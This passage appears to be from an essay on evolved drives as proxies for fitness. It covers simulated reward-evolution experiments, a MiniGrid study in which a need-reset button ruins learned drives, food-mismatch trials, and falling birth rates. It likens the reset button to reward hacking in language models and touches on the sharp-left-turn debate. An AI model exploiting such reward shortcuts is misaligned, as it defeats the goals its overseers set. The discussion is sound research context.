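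Rewards barely evolved when food was plentiful. When Kanagawa and Doya put the same food supply into three-quarters of the space, agents ate more than four times as much per step and lived much longer, but the weight for eating stayed only slightly above zero. If almost every agent finds enough to eat, a stronger liking for food hardly affects how many children it has, so the covariance in the Price equation is close to zero. Something similar happened when food was concentrated in the middle of the space. In other runs the researchers added poor food, with a fifth of the normal energy, or poisonous food, which drained energy. The weights for these foods were less stable than the weight for normal food. Each setting had only five runs, so the details are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense, because how firmly selection can fix a drive depends on how much the drive affects the number of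 offspring.

The same selection can also produce opposite drives. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators and let prey evolve a reward or a penalty for seeing them. In three of five runs, most prey came to dislike the sight of a predator. In the other two, most came to like it, and they also evolved a strong liking for each other's company. Kanagawa and Doya think grouping may have replaced individual escape as a defence. In one run, both kinds of prey coexisted as separate lineages for millions of steps, until the fearful one became more common. Agents did not evolve a fear of motionless pits, although an agent that fell into one lost a third to a half of the energy it needed to reproduce.

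### A searched reward and a reset button

All of these experiments tested rewards in the same sort of world where the rewards had been selected. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) also tested a reward in a different sort of world. The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzle worlds. Metoyer used two of them for the search, and in both the agent has to find a key and open a door.

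Each candidate reward includes four needs, which work somewhat like hunger. Seeing a new view relieves one need, picking something up relieves another, dropping something relieves the third, and opening or closing a door or box relieves the fourth. For each need, three numbers set how much it matters, how much one event relieves it, and how fast, if at all, it builds up again. The agent gets a reward for completing the task, plus a reward when its needs fall and a penalty when they rise.

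Two search methods tried 120 candidate rewards each. One sampled at random, and the other, CMA-ES, sampled mostly near candidates that had done well. Three agents were trained with each candidate on each task, for 1,440 training runs, and another 120 runs retested the six best candidates, for a total of 1,560. Metoyer predicted in advance that the reward chosen from CMA-ES would beat the one chosen from random search on both training tasks, but there was no clear difference on either. With so few runs per candidate, a search also partly selects for lucky scores, and the best CMA-ES candidate fell from 0.707 in the search to 0.587 in the retest.

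Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each reward on a task not used in the search. The scores below are success rates averaged over all of training, and an agent counts as solving the task if it succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end.

| Reward, in addition to the task reward | Mean success | Agents that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
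| Drives chosen by random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Drives chosen by CMA-ES | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed drives with task-specific events | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The searched drives clearly carried over to a new task, but a hand-designed reward that counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door did much better. The searched reward counted the first door or box of any kind and nothing after that. The new task has several doors, and Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that an agent could use up its drive to open doors before reaching the locked one. The comparison is also confounded, because the hand-designed need to open the locked door kept building up again while the searched need did not. On one of the training tasks, where both rewards counted any pick-up and any door, the searched drives did better, with a mean of 0.349 against 0.073.

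For the last test, Metoyer trained new agents with the CMA-ES reward on a task from the search. Half of them had a button that set all their needs to zero without penalty. The same button had done nothing during the search. The reset lowered mean success from 0.829 to 0.136 and the number of agents that solved the task from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with no drives had averaged 0.286 on this task, so drives that an agent could reset seem to have been worse than none, although Metoyer didn't plan a formal test of that comparison.

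Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would have pressed it on 14.3%. Pressing also didn't bring more reward than solving the task. The drives could give a reward of at most 0.64 in one attempt, and agents without the reset already collected 0.59. An agent that pressed once and then went to the goal would have received nearly all of the 0.64 as well as the task reward.

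The problem was probably in how the agents learned. A beginner that acts at random presses the button about once every seven steps, usually long before it has found the key and opened the door. After the press, three of the four needs never build up again under this reward, so neither the key nor the door brings any reward. The drives had been useful because they led beginners to the key and the door, and pressing the button removed that guidance. The agents' behaviour stayed fairly close to random.

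Metoyer (2026) got a similar result with hand-designed drives in an earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving*. With a reset, 2 of 80 agents solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without one. Metoyer also calculated that, for 200 layouts of each task, some way of solving it earned more reward than any behaviour that left it unsolved. So the reward still favoured solving the task, but the agents failed to learn this. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for every agent to solve the task again.

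This makes the reset an imperfect parallel to contraception. Contraception was also missing while the relevant drives evolved, but people who use it have not failed to learn what their drives reward. The reset is closer to the wider problem of reward hacking, which also occurs in language models, although reward hacks often do score well on the reward. The result does show that a drive can help in every setting that selected it and still fail when a single new action becomes available. Metoyer writes that "a selection environment can only select against failures it contains" and recommends including any foreseeable shortcuts in the search. The stated limits are considerable. The experiments used two training tasks and one unseen task, all from MiniGrid, with a single learning algorithm, and tested the reset on one task with one searched reward.

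### Writing fitness into the reward

A programmer can skip the search for proxies and reward fitness itself. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) does this for agents that forage, fight and reproduce on a grid. To compute an agent's reward at each step, the program adds up the fraction of its genes that each living agent shares, counting the agent itself as 1. An agent whose only living relatives are three children, each sharing half its genes, gets 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5. When an agent dies, it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with copies further in the future counting for less. The program estimates this final reward from the prospects of the surviving relatives.

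Unlike Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness, the sum includes relatives that the agent did nothing to help. This doesn't change which action is best, because the agent can't affect that part of the reward.

Agents trained this way first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Then they began to reproduce, and violence within families rose because relatives met more often. Later they learned to recognise kin and spare them. Finally, old and infertile agents let younger relatives eat them, which passed on part of their stored food. Blocking attacks within one family left that family smaller, so the cannibalism did help its genes. The researchers also used CMA-ES to evolve the behaviour of agents that did not learn during life. In a shared world, the families trained on the new reward consistently drove the evolved ones to extinction, though CMA-ES was not designed for worlds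 with several competing learners.

Agents can learn from a reward that is close to genetic fitness, and in this simulated world they did well with it. Abrantes and colleagues explain that animals have nothing like it because the reward is "given by God, and therefore, only possible within a simulation". The program reads and compares every genome, then gives each agent the result at every step. Selection couldn't give an animal such a count, since no animal can sense its own fitness, and an animal can't be rewarded for what happens after its death.

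Even with this advantage, the researchers sometimes used a proxy. To speed up training, they replaced the count of living relatives with the food those relatives collected, and called this the "sugary reward". A family that forages badly takes a while to starve, so bad foraging lowers the food reward sooner than it lowers the exact reward. Agents trained on the exact reward went through the same four stages, but less steadily.

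A designer also has to decide what to count. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) proposes three rewards for future experiments. One counts the different genotypes still alive, another counts births minus deaths, and the third counts living individuals at each step, as Abrantes and colleagues did. All three weight the count by genetic similarity. Under the first, a second copy of a genotype doesn't increase the reward and only helps if the other copy dies, whereas under the other two every extra copy increases the reward.

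The experiments they have already run are simpler. Agents play a game in which cooperating lowers the player's payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus the other's payoff times the share of genes they have in common. Cooperation then appears when that share times *b* exceeds *c*, which Rosseau and colleagues present as a match with Hamilton's rule. The match is loose because biologists usually measure relatedness against the population average, not as the share of genes in common. The 64 agents have every possible combination of six genes with two variants each, so two picked at random share half their genes on average but would be unrelated by the biologists' measure. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, the agents cooperate with a typical stranger, although natural selection wouldn't favour that.

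### From grid worlds to people

In Singh and colleagues' simulated worlds, a programmer wrote down the fitness measure, and the computer selected rewards by that measure alone. The best reward still penalised thirst, which was not part of the measure. The motives that best serve a criterion can therefore differ from it even when the criterion is explicit and never changes. Symons and others object that natural selection has no target from which human drives could depart, but that objection doesn't apply to these experiments.

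It's harder to say how large the gap should be in people. In these worlds, the fitness-based reward was given for eating, and the agents could learn what led to a meal only by happening to do it. A person who wants grandchildren can work out that children need water without learning it by trial and error. To that extent, the experiments overstate the need for proxies in a species that can reason. But they also understate it, because a successful agent ate hundreds or thousands of times in its life, while people have only a handful of births to learn from.

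The researchers also decided which rewards the search could find. Singh and colleagues offered the worm-hunting agents a reward for novelty because they expected it to help, and they set the rate at which boxes closed so that an agent would benefit from running between the two. Metoyer suspects that random guessing did about as well as CMA-ES because only about four yes-or-no choices mattered, in which case one random candidate in sixteen would get them all right. *Habitats* (2026) describes a much wider search, in which every reward is a small program that can keep track of past events, but the designers still choose what information about the world these programs receive. None of the searches included a creature that understands heredity and could want descendants for their own sake.

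A faithful copy of ancestral conditions would not necessarily predict human drives either. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, prey feared predators in some runs and were drawn to them in others, even though the rules and starting numbers were the same.

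## What happens to a drive when the environment changes

Metoyer's reset button gave the agents in a small artificial world one new action, and drives that had helped them mostly stopped helping. Animals and people also run into things that didn't exist while selection shaped their drives. *Mismatch* occurs when a trait that once served fitness no longer does because the environment has changed. Sugar is the usual example, and invented numbers make the steps easier to follow.

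### A taste for the sweetest thing in reach

Suppose ancestral fruit ranged in sweetness from 0 (hard and green) to 10 (fully ripe), and eating a piece changed the eater's fitness by its sweetness minus 4, in some small unit. Green fruit did a little harm because it took effort to pick and gave little back. A forager who found fruits with sweetness 3, 6 and 9 and ate the sweetest gained 5 units, while one who picked at random gained 2 on average. A taste for sweetness added 3 units per choice over picking at random, so it spread.

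Then shops begin to sell foods with sweetness between 10 and 20. Above 10, each extra point of sweetness reduces fitness by one unit, because the added sugar crowds out other nutrients and the eater already has plenty of energy. A food with sweetness 18 therefore changes fitness by −2. A descendant with the old taste, choosing between this food and fruits with sweetness 6 and 9, picks the 18 and loses 2 units. Picking at random would have gained 1.7 on average. The taste produces the same behaviour as before, but the result is now 3.7 units worse than picking at random, when it used to be 3 units better.

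Selection could not prevent this, because a preference for sweeter food leads to the same choices with or without an upper limit if no available food exceeds that limit. Foragers sometimes found honey, so the actual range of sweetness was wider than that of fruit. The taste is also only a response to sweetness and doesn't include the reason for it. Someone who sought sweet things only because they meant ripe food in a hungry season could notice that the season had ended.

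### Decoys, exaggerated cues and benefits that become costs

A *supernormal stimulus* exaggerates a cue beyond its past range and gets a stronger response than the natural object does. The item with sweetness 18 is an example. The tongue still measures its sweetness correctly, but the eater's preference for sweetness has no upper limit.

A *decoy* has the cue without the benefit. For example, a diet drink can taste as sweet as a ripe peach but contain almost no energy. Its sweetness may be well inside the ancestral range, so an upper limit on the sweetness people find appealing wouldn't exclude it. To tell the two apart, the drinker would have to detect something else that peaches have and diet drinks don't.

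The same food can go from helpful to harmful when the eater's circumstances change. A peach that would have helped a thin forager through a bad week adds fat to someone who has eaten enough every day for thirty years. To respond correctly, appetite would have to depend on how likely the next famine is, which people can't judge from how full they are.

Most real cases combine more than one kind of change. A chocolate bar is sweeter than most fruit and has fewer vitamins, and the person eating it usually isn't short of energy.

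### Model eggs and beer bottles

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues did the best-known experiments on supernormal stimuli in the mid-twentieth century. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, and the parent then brings up food. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers, which are wading birds, tried to sit on a giant model egg instead of their own. Oystercatchers never lay eggs that large, so this preference did the birds no harm in the wild. The experiments show that a response can keep getting stronger as its cue goes beyond the natural range, but they didn't measure any loss of offspring.

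One case from outside the laboratory is a large Australian jewel beetle whose males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the flightless females. In September 1981, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*, two entomologists near Dongara in Western Australia saw males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting off its small bumps attracted them. In a test described in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the researchers put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed him, while a male elsewhere stayed on his bottle even as ants bit his genitals.

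The bottles had long been dry, so the beer wasn't what attracted the males. The test offered them only bottles, so it can't show that they prefer a bottle to a female. The researchers also didn't vary the colour and the bumps separately. Van Den Berg (2021), in *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, calls the drive "supernormal", but on this evidence it's safer to call the bottle a decoy that may also be supernormal. A male on a bottle is wasting his time, though the test didn't measure how many matings the population lost.

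Animals often rely on cues to make decisions. When people suddenly alter the environment, a cue that used to be reliable may no longer predict a good outcome, and the evolved response to it can then reduce survival or reproduction. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call this an *evolutionary trap*. An *ecological trap* is the special case in which an animal chooses a bad place to live. Sea turtle hatchlings face an evolutionary trap on built-up beaches. They crawl towards the brightest part of the view, which used to be the horizon over the sea but may now be a row of street lamps, and many die inland of exhaustion or thirst.

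Robertson and Blumstein (2019) use the term "evolutionary trap" more narrowly, for severe cases in which animals come to prefer the option that is worst for their fitness. An animal that prefers bad habitat does worse than chance, like the shopper in the sugar example, whereas one that can't tell good habitat from bad will still choose well some of the time.

People also set such traps on purpose to control pests. Robertson et al. (2017) review these traps and find them effective and highly specific to the target species. Deliberate traps are better evidence for the mechanism than the accident with bottles, because their designers must predict which cue the pest will follow.

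Selection may eventually weaken the response to a misleading cue, but Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman warn that a population can shrink too far to recover before that happens. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* describes a model, building on the Price equation, in which extinction is more likely when people degrade habitat that animals already use than when they add an attractive bad habitat, presumably because the addition leaves the good habitat in place. Rapid evolution also has ample opportunity to save a population in the model. But humans have only about four generations in a century, so evolution is unlikely to adapt human drives to supermarkets soon.

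### Appetite in a hospital ward

Food is the human case with the best experiments. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a hospital ward for 28 days. Each participant spent two weeks on a diet made up mostly of ultra-processed foods (industrial products that combine cheap refined ingredients with additives) and two weeks on a diet without any, in random order. The two menus had similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. Staff offered each person about twice the energy they needed, let them eat as much or as little as they liked, and weighed what was left.

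Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet. All the extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed.

Participants in this trial rated the two diets about equally pleasant, which gives little support to the popular explanation that manufacturers have made food more delicious than anything in nature. They also rated the diets about equally filling for the calories they ate. But they ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and those meals had about 85% more energy per gram, excluding drinks. So fullness may have been the cue that failed. Chewing time and the bulk of a meal were once a fair guide to its energy, but soft, dense food provides more energy before people feel full.

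In a later analysis of the same trial, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) found that participants ate 57% more food by weight on the unprocessed diet, and that all 20 ate more. So they weren't simply eating until they reached a certain bulk, or they would have eaten the same weight on both diets. On the unprocessed diet, they left a good deal of steak, pasta and cream on their plates and ate large amounts of fruit and vegetables instead.

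Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people also seek vitamins and minerals. In the unprocessed meals, these came mostly from low-calorie foods, so people had to fill up on vegetables to get enough. The ultra-processed menu included fortified products that supplied both vitamins and calories. Its richest sources of vitamin A were French toast sticks and pancakes, compared with carrots and spinach on the unprocessed diet. If Brunstrom and colleagues are right, human appetite is more sensitive to nutrition than the LessWrong Wiki's test with lettuce and cheeseburgers implies, and fortification removed a limit on how much people eat.

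The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers reanalysed data from a trial designed for another purpose, and they accept that the data provide no direct evidence about mechanisms. People may also eat vegetables out of habit, or because they like them. Participants ate 99% of the blueberries but only 25% of the side salad, so sweetness probably still mattered.

### Newer trials

Hall's group then tried to separate the possible causes in a trial with four diets, which enrolled 66 people according to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*. In an interview with Liebman, Hall described results from the first half of the participants. When the ultra-processed food was dense in energy and often "hyperpalatable", meaning that it combined fat with sugar or salt, or carbohydrate with salt, they ate about 1,000 calories a day more than on a minimally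 processed diet. When it was dense but seldom hyperpalatable, they still overate, though perhaps by less. When it was neither, they didn't overeat. These interim results suggest that specific features of the food matter more than industrial processing itself. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* also supports this conclusion, since both diets in that trial were about 95% ultra-processed but differed in how fast people ate them.

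*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 55 adults in England ate each type of diet at home for eight weeks. Both diets followed the official British guidelines. Participants lost weight on both, but about twice as much on the minimally processed one.

*Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) reviews these results along with a Japanese trial by Hamano and colleagues and a Danish trial by Preston and colleagues.

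| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Extra intake on the ultra-processed diet | Weight change, ultra-processed vs other diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 20 | 2 weeks | 508 calories a day | +0.9 kg vs −0.9 kg |
| Hamano and colleagues | 9 | 1 week | 814 calories a day | 1.1 kg more gained |
| Preston and colleagues | 43 | 3 weeks | No significant difference | No significant change vs a loss |
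| Dicken and colleagues | 55 | 8 weeks | 327 calories a day (self-reported) | −1.05% vs −2.06% |

Louie objects that the diets in every trial differed in many ways besides processing, so the trials can't isolate its effect. This matters for food policy, but less for the argument about drives, which requires only that some feature of modern food distorts appetite.

A more serious objection to that argument is that the effect may not last. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, note that intake on Hall's ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day. They calculate that the difference between the diets would have almost disappeared within another two weeks. But that is a lot to infer from a fourteen-day trend, and the difference was still 459 calories a day in the final week. They also point out that American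 obesity rose from about 12% to almost 35% between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet stayed within a few percentage points of its 1988 level. So the amount of processed food can't fully explain the rise, although the products themselves may have changed. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* is more favourable to the trials and concludes that they "converge on unfavourable acute effects". The short-term effect on appetite seems real, at least for some kinds of food, but the trials are too short to show how much it contributes to obesity.

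We learn even less about reproduction from these studies. None counted children or lasted long enough to do so. Preston and colleagues came closest by studying men aged 20 to 35. Louie reports that some hormones involved in making sperm changed on the ultra-processed diet, but sperm quality did not get significantly worse. The men also followed the diet for only three weeks, which is less time than sperm take to develop, and it had about twenty times as much added sugar as the comparison diet.

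Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that eating only the tastiest foods now makes it harder to find a mate and have children. This may be true of such an extreme diet, but these trials don't show it for ordinary overeating. Heart disease and many other harms of excess weight mostly come after people have had their children, and with birth control, family size depends less on physical condition. The trials support the claim that appetite can lead people to eat more than their bodies need, but they don't show that people with stronger appetites now leave fewer descendants, which a mismatch in the strict sense requires.

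### What evidence a claim of mismatch needs

Stories about mismatch are easy to invent, because a writer can take a modern problem and imagine a past in which the same tendency was useful. Popular accounts, for example, trace gambling to a love of novelty that helped foragers find new food, and burnout at work to a stress system that evolved for brief dangers. Gould and Lewontin's criticism of adaptive stories applies even more strongly to mismatch, because a claim of mismatch needs evidence both that the trait helped in the past and that it does harm now.

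Researchers have to identify the cue, ideally by varying it while keeping everything else the same, and show that responding to it used to help. They also have to show that the response now leads to a worse outcome than another available option. That outcome has to be survival or offspring, since a habit can make people ill or miserable without affecting how many descendants they have. They should also check that the new environment didn't create the tendency. If advertising taught people to want a snack, for example, that desire may not be an old drive.

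The sea turtles come close to meeting this standard. Biologists know that hatchlings head for the light, which on a dark beach takes them to the sea. A hatchling that dies beside a road has left no descendants, although the effect on turtle numbers has been hard to measure. For the beetles, a shiny, brown, dimpled surface very likely used to indicate a female, but the evidence on the exact cue and on lost offspring is thin. For human appetite, researchers have partly identified the cues and measured overeating directly. The past benefit is plausible, since foragers often had to get through lean periods, but nobody can measure it now, and evidence about the effect on offspring is missing.

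A good claim of mismatch also makes predictions that can fail. The idea that people overeat ultra-processed food because it tastes better predicted higher ratings for pleasantness, and Hall's participants didn't give them. (Dicken's participants did prefer its flavours, so the idea may still be right for some menus.)

### Repair by learning and culture

Learning can change the behaviour a drive leads to, even if the drive stays the same. Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005) discuss in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* how native animals may adapt to an invading species through evolution or learning. Learning works best when the harm is quick and obvious, as with Samuelson and Swinkels's mushroom, which makes people sick right after the meal. Weight gain is much harder to learn from, because it builds up over many meals and no single meal seems responsible.

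People can also learn from other people's experience, through nutrition science, food labels and family cooking. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that knowledge of nutrition sometimes affects what people eat even when it conflicts with their cravings. The trial in England gives some idea of how much culture could change people's diets. Its participants usually got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. When somebody else chose their meals, which were still ultra-processed but followed the guidelines, they reported eating about 290 fewer calories a day than before.

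Advice alone seems to do less. Dicken and colleagues report that fewer than 0.1% of British adults follow all the guidelines. Rutigliani and colleagues describe a trial of 350 overweight pregnant women in which those who received nutrition counselling did not eat significantly less ultra-processed food than the control group. In another trial, people with obesity were supposed to get at most 5% of their calories from such food, but still got about 14% after a year.

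When people do override a sweet tooth, they usually want to be healthy, look good or live to see their grandchildren. None of these goals is the same as wanting as many descendants as possible. Resisting sugar brings their behaviour closer to what would maximise fitness only to the extent that health or looks still go along with having more children.

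## Contraception, falling birth rates and the human record

Birth records are a more direct test of whether human drives still serve fitness than the food trials, which measured calories and body weight rather than number of children. But a low birth rate alone doesn't show that the drives no longer serve fitness. For most of history women had many babies and lost many of them, and the world's population grew very slowly, so the average couple can have raised only slightly more than two children to adulthood. A couple with two healthy children today does about as well. Better evidence would be that people could easily raise more children and choose not to, or that those who get the most of what they are driven to seek, such as status or sex, no longer have more children than others.

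### How far births have fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if birth rates at each age stayed as they are in a given year. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, put the world's rate at about 5 in 1950 and a little above 2 today. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Replacement fertility, the rate at which each generation has just enough children to replace itself, is about 2.1 where few children die. For the world as a whole it is nearer 2.2, according to Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*. In August 2026 the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that humanity was probably below replacement for the first time. Their abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a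 Shrinking World* (2026).

Many countries have fertility rates far below replacement level. The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026). Japan's was 1.14 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. South Korea's fell from 1.23 in 2010 to 0.72 in 2023, and at that rate a hundred women would have 72 children, about 35 of them girls. Africa is the main exception. PRB's *Beyond the Headlines* puts the average there at 4.1 and Chad's rate at 6.0, though African rates are falling too.

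A yearly birth rate can exaggerate the decline when women are having their children later. Geruso and Spears therefore also looked at how many children women had had by the end of their reproductive years. Where that number has fallen low, it hasn't recovered. More women have no children, and mothers have fewer.

### Wealth, status and the number of children

Births fell as people got richer, which is odd if people use resources the way other animals do. Wealth used to go with larger families. The review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (2025) describes about 15,000 wills left by English men between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. The pattern persists in parts of rural Ghana, where a man must pay four cows for each marriage and may have several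 wives. In *Socioeconomic status determines sex-dependent survival of human offspring*, researchers who visited one such area every year from 2002 to 2010 estimated 6.0 lifetime offspring for men in rich households and 3.4 for men in poor ones. The difference was much smaller for women, at 3.1 against 2.7.

Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, argued that people in modern cities with more wealth, success or measured ability had fewer children, reversing the earlier pattern. The exception was people who had their families between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining complained that sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection, mostly cited those years. He called the reversal the central theoretical problem of their field.

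Later findings are more mixed. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* (Stulp, Sear and colleagues, 2016) used an American survey that has followed 12,686 people born between 1957 and 1964. Women with higher incomes had fewer surviving children in all three ethnic groups compared. White and Hispanic men with higher incomes had more, and these men had their families well after Vining's exceptional period. Black men with higher median incomes had fewer children, but black men with higher net worth (assets minus debts) had more. White women with higher net worth also had more children.

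The result for women is hard to interpret, because children often reduce their mothers' earnings. Stulp and colleagues partly dealt with this by measuring income at every age. An earlier analysis of the same survey had used income in 2010, when the respondents were at least 45 and had nearly all finished having children. Men also reported 7% fewer surviving children than women did, probably because some left out or didn't know about children from earlier relationships.

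Whatever the direction of these effects, there isn't much variation for wealth to explain. Among white Americans in the survey, two-child families were about twice as common as they would be if everyone had children at the same average rate and chance did the rest. And Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2023), in *The Economics of Fertility*, report that in high-income countries the old link between higher income and fewer children has flattened and in some places reversed. It would be wrong, then, to say that status now reliably reduces reproduction. In rich countries it has lost most of the large effect it had for men, which is enough for a mismatch. (All these studies measure the wealth people obtained, and a strong drive for wealth is not the same thing.)

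### Do small families pay off later?

In several theoretical models, having few children can still serve fitness if those children do so well that they leave more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* by tracing 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009.

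Children from small families did better in life. Those from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and adult incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than those from families with seven or more. (A standard deviation measures the usual spread between people.) The advantage faded over generations, but some of it reached the great-grandchildren. Family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the children and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren.

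The advantage didn't lead to more descendants. Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness by adding up the children that every living descendant could still expect to have, weighted by relatedness. This estimate rose almost linearly with the person's own number of children, without leveling off even in the largest families. People in the study had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have given them the most descendants. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84, so counting children is a reasonable way to approximate long-term fitness in a society like this one.

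People in the study from the highest social class had slightly more children than those from unskilled workers' homes, by about 0.16 standard deviations. This seems to be another case of Vining's exception, since most of them had their children between the late 1930s and the 1960s. Among later generations the class difference disappeared or reversed.

These records cover one region of one country with a generous welfare state, and parents who choose small families may differ in other ways from parents who don't. Four generations may also be too few, because wealth might matter most in a famine or war that comes once in ten generations, and records this short can't rule that out. But the benefit in the rare disaster would have to be very large to make up for having half as many descendants in every ordinary generation.

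### Contraception, investment and imitation

The simplest explanation of small families is that people evolved to want sex, which used to lead to children and with contraception usually doesn't. The best evidence comes from *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (Pérusse, 1993), which studied a representative sample of French-Canadian men. Their social status did not correlate with how many children they had. Pérusse then used how often they had sex to estimate how many children they would have had without contraception. Status explained as much as 62% of the variation in this "potential fertility". High-status men were still having the sex that would once have given them large families, and Pérusse attributes the lack of those children to contraception and monogamy. The estimate relies on the men's own accounts of their sex lives and assumes they would have behaved the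 same if every encounter had risked a pregnancy.

Contraception can't be the whole explanation of falling birth rates, because births began falling long before the pill. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner date the start of the decline to 1884 in Great Britain and 1886 in Denmark. Couples could already have fewer children by marrying late, abstaining or withdrawing. Contraception also works only for people who use it, and a couple who wanted ten children could stop using it. Its effect shows how much human reproduction had depended on sexual desire. While sex reliably led to babies, a strong separate wish for many children would have added few births, so selection for that wish would have been weak.

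*Investment in fewer children.* The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed that people evolved to seek wealth and status for themselves and their children, and to limit their families when more children would get in the way. In the past, this left people with more descendants, because richer children were more likely to survive and marry. Now nearly all children survive anyway, and spending a lot on each child brings rewards in school and work, so the same motives lead to small families that no longer produce more descendants. The Swedish results match what this account predicts.

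This explanation fits the latest declines less well. In the Swedish data, having few children helped the children of well-off parents most, so one might expect the well-off to be cutting back. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They don't think any of the usual explanations accounts for this, and conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Commenting on their paper at Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen says he suspects that birth control played a part, with a delay, and that it is much harder to get in practice than some superficial accounts suggest.

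*Imitation.* People may also copy the family sizes they see around them. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner tried to predict the year in which each country's birth rate would begin to fall. Income per person alone predicted it badly, scoring 0.08 out of a possible 1. Adding the number of other countries that had already started raised the score to 0.36, and allowing for closeness between countries raised it to 0.40. Countries that were both nearby and similar in language mattered most. Neighbours with related languages also share traders, doctors and government advisers, so this doesn't prove that people were copying one another's families. But the preference for exactly two children in the American survey also looks like a social norm, and it's hard to see why contraception or the cost of schooling would produce it.

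These explanations are compatible. Contraception made it easy to have sex without having children, while ambition for one's children and the example of other people help explain why so many couples wanted to. But unless the wish for descendants is fairly weak, none of them explains why people didn't use their new wealth to have more children.

### Limiting births before modern contraception

People have long limited the size of their families. Europeans married late, and some never married, which kept their birth rates lower than those of most other societies even before the modern decline. Parents in many societies also killed or abandoned some newborns, often when food was short or an older child still needed its mother's milk.

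Infanticide does not necessarily reduce a mother's fitness. If she had too little milk for two infants, trying to raise both could mean losing both. As in Bergstrom's example of birth spacing, having as many babies as possible does not maximize the number who survive to adulthood. Goodman and colleagues cite some evidence, though it is disputed, that family sizes in traditional societies were close to the number that left the most descendants. Earlier limits on births therefore don't show that human drives had already diverged from fitness. In modern Sweden, by contrast, people stopped well short of the number of children they could successfully raise.

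### The case that humans are an evolutionary success

Nate Soares has used contraception as an example of minds turning away from what selection favoured. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Jacob Cannell replied that this overlooks how numerous humans have become. He counts the population of a typical great ape species as a modest success, and the human population is more than ten thousand times larger. If intelligence regularly led minds to abandon reproduction, he argues, there should be ruins of clever species that died out soon after developing technology, and nobody has found any. Cannell thinks it doesn't matter that people fail to think about fitness, since a mind that thought only about fitness would probably have been a worse design. He adds that some people do deliberately pursue descendants, as the old nobility did in its concern with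 bloodlines.

Cannell is partly right. Drives that aim at things other than genetic fitness led humans to a population of eight billion, and anyone who claims that a mind with proxies must fail by the standard that shaped it has to explain that growth. The early part of the human record supports Cannell much more than examples about condoms suggest.

But a large population doesn't show that its members aim at fitness. One commenter on Cannell's essay suggested measuring success by total body mass, and noted that cattle then do even better than humans because people breed them for food. Cattle's success by this measure doesn't show that they want descendants.

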